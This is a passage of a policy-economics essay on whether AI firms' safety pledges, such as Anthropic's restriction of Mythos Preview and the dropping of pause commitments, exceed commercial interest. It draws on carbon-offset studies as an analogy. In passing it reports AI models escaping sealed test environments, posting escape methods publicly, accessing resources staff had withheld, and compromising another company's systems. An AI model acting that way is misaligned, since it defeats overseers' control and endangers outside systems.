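Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some earlier comparisons had shown the two models level, either because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview or because both models were close to the maximum score.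 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reported significant gains on simulated attacks with many steps. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it before.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. At curl, a heavily checked code library, the new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

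Anthropic's warning therefore had a real basis, particularly for exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. This counts against the view that the restriction was only a publicity stunt, but it doesn't show that the danger was the reason for the restriction.

Anthropic's own customers also faced some of the danger. When researchers told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sealed test environment, it succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. During internal use, the model several times accessed resources that staff had deliberately kept from it. The worst incidents involved early versions, but Anthropic still urged participants not to use the model where reckless actions could do lasting harm. Any software company would hesitate to sell a product that might wreck its customers' systems. Only the concern for outsiders,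 such as a hospital that criminals might attack with the model, clearly goes beyond commercial caution.

### What the restriction cost Anthropic

Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. He had a reason to stress the sacrifice, and the company has not published an estimate of the lost business, so an assessor has to estimate it as a range.

The most important unknown is how much computing power Mythos Preview needed. If chips were scarce, Anthropic could have served it to the public only by taking chips away from other models. Suppose those chips would otherwise have run Opus, which was priced at a fifth as much per token. If Mythos Preview needed five times as much computing power per token as Opus, a chip would have earned the same from either model, and withholding Mythos Preview cost nothing in immediate sales. If it needed only three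 times as much, a chip would have earned 5/3 as much from Mythos Preview as from Opus. If it needed eight times as much, a chip would have earned only 5/8 as much, so selling Mythos Preview would have reduced Anthropic's revenue.

At $30 billion a year, Anthropic would have earned about $5.2 billion in nine weeks. Suppose that a general release would have moved a tenth of its customers' computing power, which earned $520 million over that period, to Mythos Preview. Suppose also that participants used all $100 million of their credits, and that the chips they used could have earned $60 million, $100 million or $160 million from Opus, depending on how much computing power Mythos Preview needs. The table gives N, the firm's net gain from the restriction, in millions of dollars.

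| | Needs 3 times Opus's computing power | Needs 5 times | Needs 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sales from keeping the chips on Opus | −347 | 0 | +195 |
| Credits and donations | −64 | −104 | −164 |
| N if the attention brought no extra business | −411 | −104 | +31 |
| N if it brought $300 million in later profit | −111 | +196 | +331 |

Whether N is positive or negative depends on the model's running cost and the value of the attention, neither of which outsiders know. The share of computing power that would have moved is also a guess.

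The table leaves out other effects that could be just as large. Some customers may have gone to OpenAI while they waited, which would lower N. But a public release without defenses against distillation might have helped a rival catch up. If that had shortened Anthropic's lead by half a month, the restriction saved it $150 million, at the $300 million a month assumed for the invented developer in the weight-security example. The middle column would then be positive even if the attention was worth nothing. Avoided lawsuits and accidents would raise N further.

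The investment test's result is therefore "uncertain". Anthropic could narrow the range by disclosing the model's running cost and how many customers had asked to buy it. Its plans from before the hacking tests would be even more useful. If managers had scheduled a general release for April and canceled it after seeing the results, they probably did so because of the danger. According to the leaked draft, the model would be very expensive for customers, which suggests that Anthropic expected to sell it at some point but doesn't show when or to whom.

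Anthropic may also have been willing to lose money. Amodei said in the same interview that the company gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off access to its models in China, when that was a significant fraction of its revenue. If it would accept a similar loss to keep a dangerous model from criminals, it might have withheld Mythos Preview without a pledge, even in the worst case in the table. The restriction would then go beyond commercial interest, but a pledge would not have changed Anthropic's decision.

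Anthropic's safety policy contained something like a pledge. Understanding AI noted that the company promised to delay releasing a model with significant capabilities if no other company had released one. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument for release or lost its lead. Anthropic could therefore stop waiting once a rival caught up, which is when it would have lost the most customers by waiting.

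### What comparable firms did

Few firms had a comparable model to hold back in spring 2026, and OpenAI was the only clear example. On a test of complete cyberattacks that Epoch AI included in its index, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark succeeded in none. Google and Meta made those models public, but that doesn't show what they would have done with a model that was much better at hacking. Mistral and DeepSeek let anyone download their main models, so they can't choose who uses them.

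OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April with safeguards against misuse. On May 7 it began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access:

- Ordinary users get standard safeguards, and the model refuses to write a working exploit.
- Verified defenders get fewer refusals for work such as analyzing malware or checking a repair.
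- A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test.

The most restricted version was not meant to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, only more willing to do it.

OpenAI restricted the version of its model with fewer safeguards but did not withhold the model from the public entirely. However this is counted, a single peer is too few for the common-practice formula.

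The comparison is also imperfect because GPT-5.5 was less dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that testing suggested GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, but Epoch AI's later review found a larger gap in exploiting them. OpenAI might have withheld GPT-5.5 if it had been as capable as Mythos Preview.

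By June, Anthropic had adopted much the same arrangement as OpenAI, with a guarded model for everyone and a less guarded one for vetted users. Both firms kept some form of vetted access for their strongest hacking tools, and refusing to sell a finished model at all remained rare. The tiers are commercially useful because security companies are good customers, and vetting lets a developer sell to them with less risk of supplying a criminal. OpenAI may also have been responding to Glasswing. Amodei argued in the Bloomberg interview that rivals copy Anthropic's practices even while they attack the company. If OpenAI was doing that here, its later program is no evidence that Anthropic would have restricted access anyway.

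### The export-control order

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning from a US company that researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

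Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws found by this method as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented.

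The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the order on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) recorded. Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter cited by the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

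An assessor should not count those 18 days as restraint by Anthropic. The shutdown doesn't distinguish a company that cared only about money from one that cared only about safety, because both would have obeyed the order. The order belongs in the no-pledge scenario with other legal duties. Anthropic's objection suggests that it would have kept selling Fable 5 without the order, but that isn't evidence of recklessness, since the company believed its safeguards were adequate.

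OpenAI's next release is harder to classify. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had made such a request before a release. On June 26 OpenAI began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the limit as voluntary. An executive order that month had also proposed that firms voluntarily give the government early access for up to 30 days before a broader release. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. The limited launch is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without pressure, and an assessor should not count it as a firm choosing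 restricted access for its own reasons.

The June order also changed the investment test for later releases, because before it a developer would probably have put the chance of a recall close to zero. If a sudden recall would cost a developer $500 million, and a limited launch would cut the chance of one from 25 to 5 percent, the limited launch is worth $100 million to the developer. If it costs $60 million in delayed sales, the developer has a commercial reason to choose it, and a pledge to do so fails the test.

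### When several motives are each sufficient

The evidence on Mythos Preview is compatible with more than one motive, and more than one may have been enough on its own for Anthropic to withhold the model. Suppose Anthropic would have withheld it because of the danger even with unlimited chips, and would have withheld it for lack of chips even if it had been harmless. Then the public would have waited even without the safety motive, so that motive changed nothing, even if it was completely sincere. The same is true of the chip shortage.

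An assessor who asks only why Anthropic withheld the model can therefore get the truthful answer that it was dangerous and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Safety and commercial motives are more likely to lead to the same decision to delay a release than to the same details. Scarcity might have produced a shorter delay or a different list of customers. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that commercial motives alone would have kept the model from the public for the full nine weeks, a 30 percent chance of a four-week delay, and a 20 percent chance of an immediate release. The expected delay is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.7 weeks, so the safety motive added 3.3 weeks on average. The probabilities are illustrative, but an estimate of this kind is more reasonable than crediting safety with all nine weeks or none.

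Judging by the public evidence, Anthropic would probably have limited access to Mythos Preview in some way for commercial reasons, because the model was expensive to run and the company was short of chips. Safety concerns probably changed who got the model. If Anthropic had acted only for commercial reasons, it would have favored the customers who paid most, and it would have had less reason to turn away a bank willing to pay full price or to give open-source maintainers free access. It is uncertain whether safety concerns also lengthened the delay.

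The later restriction on Mythos 5 is the clearest sign that Anthropic took misuse seriously, since a chip shortage can't explain it. But a pledge in late 2026 to vet the users of such a model would probably add little. OpenAI already has a similar program, vetted security firms pay for access, and a developer that skips the vetting risks another government order. A pledge would be much more likely to go beyond commercial interest if it kept an unusually dangerous model from the public even when chips were plentiful and a rival was already selling something similar. Anthropic's policy did not promise this, because it made an exception for when the company had lost its lead.

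## Checking a verdict against what firms do when incentives change

The investment test and the common-practice test both depend on estimates that an assessor makes from outside the firm. If the assessor misjudges the private return or picks the wrong peers, the calculation will still produce a verdict, with no sign of the mistake, so it is worth checking the verdict against evidence from outside the calculation. Carbon market regulators had standard rules, detailed applications and outside auditors, but without such a check they still approved many projects that did not need the credits.

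### The record of the tests in carbon markets

In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) reviewed the CDM's rules, and how real projects had applied them, for the European Commission. They concluded that 85 percent of the projects they covered, and 73 percent of the credits those projects could supply from 2013 to 2020, were unlikely to represent emission cuts that were both additional and not overestimated. Only 2 percent of projects and 7 percent of credits were highly likely to do so. A project can be additional and still claim too large a cut, so the 85 percent is not a failure rate for the additionality tests alone.

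The results varied greatly by project type. Wind farms, hydroelectric dams and waste-heat recovery were unlikely to be additional, while projects that captured methane from landfills or coal mines, which depend more on the credits, were very likely to be. Assessors of AI pledges can expect a similar pattern, with the most reliable verdicts on measures that bring the firm almost no private return.

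Cames and colleagues blamed part of the problem on project developers knowing much more than regulators about their own costs and plans. AI companies have the same advantage over assessors.

### How researchers caught the wind farms

Reviewing the rules can show that a test is easy to pass, but not which projects would have gone ahead without credits. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) identified some of these projects by studying over 1,000 wind farms in India. They estimated that at least 52 percent of approved offsets went to projects that developers would very likely have built anyway. India should have been a favorable case for the CDM, because experts had expected credits to help investors there overcome the high initial cost of wind power.

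The method avoids calculating any project's profit:

1. For each credited farm, the researchers looked for uncredited farms that developers had built in the same state and year. Farms in such a pair sold power at the same price and faced the same taxes.
2. They compared the two farms on capacity, windiness and distance from the electricity grid. A larger farm on a windier site with a shorter connection should be more profitable.
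3. If the credited farm was at least as good on all three, they concluded that its developer would have built it without credits.

Let R be the lowest profit at which an investor would build a farm. Let Vₘ be the profit of the uncredited farm, and Vₙ the profit of the credited farm without its credits. Someone built the uncredited farm, so Vₘ ≥ R. The credited farm was the better prospect even without its credits, so Vₙ ≥ Vₘ. Therefore Vₙ ≥ R, which means an investor would have built the credited farm without the credits.

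A 2021 version of the study by Calel and colleagues compares two wind farms in the state of Gujarat, built ten miles apart and finished in the same year. The 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi received credits, while the 7.5-megawatt farm at Surajbari did not. The Surajbari site was also about 5 percent less productive per megawatt and three miles farther from a substation. If the smaller farm was worth building without credits, the larger one almost certainly was too.

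That version covered 1,350 farms, of which 472 had registered for credits. The researchers found a worse uncredited farm for 265 of the 472, or 56 percent. This is a minimum, because a credited farm may have been profitable without credits even if nobody built a worse one nearby.

They also compared the CDM's choices with a lottery that picked the same number of farms at random each year. In 997 of every 1,000 draws, the lottery gave fewer offsets to these suspect farms than the CDM did. One likely reason is that applying for credits was expensive, so developers mostly applied for their largest and best projects. The board approved 98 percent of the 666 Indian wind applications that reached it, so it did little to correct this.

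The result depends on accurate measurements of the farms. When the researchers assumed that credited sites were 20 percent less windy and 20 percent farther from the grid than they had estimated, the suspect share fell from 56 to 36 percent. When they required two worse farms instead of one, it fell to 34 percent.

A bigger uncertainty is whether credits made some farms larger, as they might have at Jangi. To allow for this, Calel and colleagues assumed that, without credits, each suspect farm would have been only as large as the next-biggest worse farm. This lowered their estimate of the offsets that went to capacity that developers would have built anyway from 28 million tonnes to about 9 million.

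### Looking for a weaker firm that does the same

The same reasoning works for AI safety. If a firm with weaker commercial reasons takes a measure without having pledged it, a firm that did pledge it may have had enough commercial reason to take it anyway. To check this, the assessor lists everything that makes the measure profitable, then looks for a firm that takes the measure without a pledge, operates under the same laws, and stands to gain no more from any item on the list.

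Suppose Firm A pledges five weeks of outside testing for each model. Firms B and C have made no such pledge, and a week of testing costs all three the same.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from businesses | $8 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Assets it could lose in lawsuits | $40 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Share of that revenue from banks and hospitals | 40% | 20% | 70% |
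| Weeks of outside testing per model | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Firm B has less reason in every respect to pay for testing than Firm A, yet it still pays for two weeks. Firm A would probably have paid for at least that much without its pledge, so the pledge adds at most three weeks. Firm C tests for five weeks, but it depends more on cautious customers than Firm A does, so its testing is weak evidence about whether Firm A would have paid for the other three weeks anyway.

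This check needs only one suitable firm, whereas the common-practice formula needs more than three. The assessor also doesn't have to put a price on reputation or the risk of a lawsuit. The main difficulty is finding firms that have made no pledge. For example, the check gives no verdict on outside testing, because only two companies in the AI Safety Index had not promised such testing, and neither is known to arrange any. Failing to find a weaker firm doesn't prove that a pledge is additional, just as a wind farm that received credits may have been profitable without them even if no neighboring farm is worse.

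Security measures are easier to check because they can be compared with what ordinary companies do with less commercial incentive. If a software company with no valuable model encrypts its files and pays for outside security reviews, a leading AI developer has even more reason to do so. It is therefore doubtful that a pledge to reach RAND's level 2, which consists mostly of such measures, goes beyond what the developer would do for commercial reasons. Ordinary companies offer no similar comparison for biological weapons tests.

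The check can mislead if the weaker firm acts on its values. Investors in wind farms mostly want a profit, but the founder of a small AI company may pay for testing out of fear of a catastrophe. The assessor can guard against this by looking for a second weaker firm, as Calel and colleagues did. The assessor should also use the weaker firm's practice from before the pledge, as in the common-practice test, in case the weaker firm later imitated the pledging firm.

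### Comparing firms before and after they pledge

If researchers have records from several years, they can compare how much firms changed after pledging with how much other firms changed over the same period:

Effect = (pledgers after − pledgers before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose firms that pledged went from two weeks of testing per model to six, while the others went from one week to three. The pledgers added four weeks and the others added two, so the estimated effect of the pledge is two weeks. But both groups tripled their testing, so an assessor who compares percentage changes would find no effect. A conclusion that depends on whether the assessor compares weeks or percentages deserves little confidence.

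The comparison is also misleading if the firms that join differ from those that don't. In *Paying to pollute*, Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025) compared Chinese manufacturers that sold CDM offsets with similar firms that did not. Applicants had predicted that their emissions would fall by 20 percent. Instead, emissions rose by 49 percent over four years at firms with registered projects, and by 25 percent at firms whose applications the board had rejected.

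Offsets caused only part of the 49 percent rise. Using a model of how firms invest and apply, Chen and colleagues attributed 70 percent of it to selection, because fast-growing firms were more likely to take part. They attributed the other 30 percent to firms that became more efficient and used the savings to expand. AI companies that sign pledges may also be growing faster than others, and a growing company would probably hire more testers even without a pledge.

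American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary code of safety and environmental conduct, after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. The program had no real penalties at the time, so a company could benefit from a member's reputation without following the code.

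In its 33/50 program, the EPA asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Releases fell by more than that, but the law was already phasing out two of the chemicals. *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) left those two out and found that joining the program had not reduced emissions in most industries.

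In the Climate Challenge program, electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would limit greenhouse gases. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) found no significant difference overall in emissions cuts between utilities that joined and those that did not. Early joiners cut their emissions more than late joiners. They may have taken the promise more seriously, or joined early because they already planned cuts.

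Selection can also make a pledge look less effective than it is, if companies with poor records join to repair their reputations. The best protection is to measure each firm several times before it pledges. If future signers were already improving faster than others, the assessor should expect them to keep doing so and credit the pledge only with any change beyond that. Nobody has done this for the White House commitments, so the higher scores of the first seven signers may reflect a gap that existed before the pledge.

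### What happened to the promises to pause

A pledge can start to conflict with a firm's commercial interests after the firm makes it. How the firm then acts is evidence that neither test could have provided in advance. Promises to pause AI development are the most important example so far.

Anthropic originally promised in its safety policy that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would put stronger safeguards in place, and would pause if it couldn't do so in time. In February 2026 it dropped the general promise to pause. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

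Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, pointed out that a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to Williams and Freund, the main change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead, instead of starting from strong ones that it could lower if rivals did less.

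Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, said the old policy had put Anthropic under great pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgments. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

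Other companies made similar changes. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. By July 2026, Axios reported, the AI Safety Index's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Less is publicly known about Google DeepMind's reasons, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the company's chief executive had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

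Meta's case is less clear than the reviewers' summary implies. Meta (2025) labeled its response to a critical risk "Stop development", while its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, uses the label "Develop with Mitigations". But the newer framework still allows development to continue only if Meta has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. It also covers loss of control over AI, which the earlier framework did not. The detailed rules seem to have changed less than the labels, although in both versions Meta decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

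### What dropping or keeping a pledge shows

Anthropic treated its promises very differently depending on what they were likely to cost.

| Promise | What Anthropic did in February 2026 | Had it already taken effect? | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and security against attackers without state backing (ASL-3) | Kept it, whatever rivals do | Yes, in May 2025 | "Reasonable", by its own account |
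| Stronger security, around RAND's level 4 | Turned it into a recommendation for the industry | No | High |
| Pausing if safeguards are inadequate | Dropped it, except in two situations | No | Possibly very high |
| Trying to match a rival's better safeguard | Added it | New | Limited, since it applies only if Anthropic's cost or effort would be no greater than the rival's |

This pattern supports the investment test's verdicts that level 3 security paid for itself and level 4 usually did not. However, Anthropic had already built its ASL-3 protections. A firm that has already spent $50 million building a system may keep it if it returns $10 million a year and costs $5 million a year to run, even if the firm would not have built it for that return. A measure that a firm keeps may therefore have been expensive to adopt.

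A firm may also keep an expensive pledge because its leaders believe in it, because the law now requires the measure, or because breaking it would embarrass the firm. Anthropic kept its classifiers even when they added almost a quarter to computing costs, and its chief executive worried that rivals would drop theirs to save money. A pledge can also survive because the situation it covers has never arisen. For example, a firm that promises to stop all work if a model escapes doesn't have to act on that promise unless one does.

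Dropping a pledge is better evidence that it was costly, but it isn't proof. Anthropic removed its promise before it ever had to pause, so the relevant cost was the one it expected. If a firm sees a 20 percent chance that its pledge will force a three-month pause next year, at a cost of $1 billion a month, the expected cost is 0.2 × 3 × $1 billion = $600 million. That is a strong reason to change the policy in advance.

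A firm might also drop a pledge because the measure doesn't work or the wording is too vague to apply. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe would hold even if a pause cost the company nothing. But Kaplan and Karnofsky both referred to competition, so cost probably mattered too. The assessor should look for such remarks, or for internal estimates of lost revenue, before concluding that a dropped pledge was costly.

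Even then, the firm should get little credit for the promise itself. A promise to pause easily passes the investment test because pausing loses money, but it adds a delay only if the firm keeps it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a three-month pause will be necessary, and a 10 percent chance that the firm will then keep its promise. If the firm would never pause without the promise, the expected delay is 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.06 months, or about two days.

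A firm that has weakened its promises may still take costly measures. In August 2026, more than a year after loosening its policy, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and that new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI called the cost of securing its research systems "great" but gave no total. Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

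OpenAI had reasons to pause apart from any pledge. Its models had recently broken out of a test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, so continuing unchanged would have risked another incident shortly before an expected stock-market listing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, more researchers would have left. But OpenAI also acted because its next model might have reached the "critical" threshold in its safety policy, so the policy, even in its looser form, may have influenced the decision. To separate these motives, an assessor would need to know whether managers decided to pause before they learned the model might cross the threshold.

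### Pledges that only record existing practice

The strongest objection to these checks is that a pledge can be useful even if it adds nothing when the firm makes it. A firm that already tests each model for two weeks might promise to keep doing so. This adds no testing now, but it may stop the firm from cutting back later. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that competition would lead the firm to drop its testing next year, and the promise lowers this to 10 percent. The promise then adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 weeks of testing per model next year, on average.

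Wildeford argued in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies take such promises seriously because breaking them can lead to public anger and government action. He accepted that this works only if people are paying attention, and noted that Google had withdrawn its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic's change broke the company's word, but their disapproval did not prevent the change.

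The best evidence that pledges prevent backsliding would come from comparing firms that follow the same practice when only some have pledged to. If a chip shortage made testing more expensive for all of them and only the unpledged firms cut back, the pledge probably mattered. A memo in which managers rejected a cut because of the pledge would also help. The assessor should also compare successive versions of a policy, since a firm can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

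A pledge can also spread a practice to other firms. Anthropic claimed that its policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* traces the company's approach partly to a METR proposal, which could have influenced several firms independently. Internal records could help separate these influences. The assessor should also check that the firms adopted real safeguards, since a document is much easier to copy than a security program. Weaker promises can spread too. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to lower their own commitments.

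Finally, a pledge can make it easier to pass a law. Wildeford pointed out that airlines adopted many safety standards voluntarily before regulators made them compulsory, and that a practice's success in a few firms is evidence that a rule requiring it would be workable. Common practice can also affect lawsuits, because courts consider what similar companies do when deciding whether a firm took reasonable care. A firm that pledges to keep doing what it already does may therefore raise the standard for competitors that do less.

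Leading AI companies were already publishing safety policies when California and New York made them compulsory. But Gallagher noted that Anthropic met California's requirement with a separate and much thinner document, so its more detailed promises did not become legally binding. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework for legal compliance, and said its main safety policy included practices that went beyond the law.

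Before crediting a pledge with bringing about a law, an assessor would want evidence that lawmakers relied on the pledge, such as early drafts that borrowed its wording or testimony that existing practice had persuaded them firms could afford to comply. The law should also require the practice itself, such as two weeks of testing, so that a firm can't stop when competition increases. A firm can get around a law that only requires it to follow its own policies by rewriting them first. If lawmakers put off a stronger rule because companies had already promised to act, the assessor should count that delay against the pledge.
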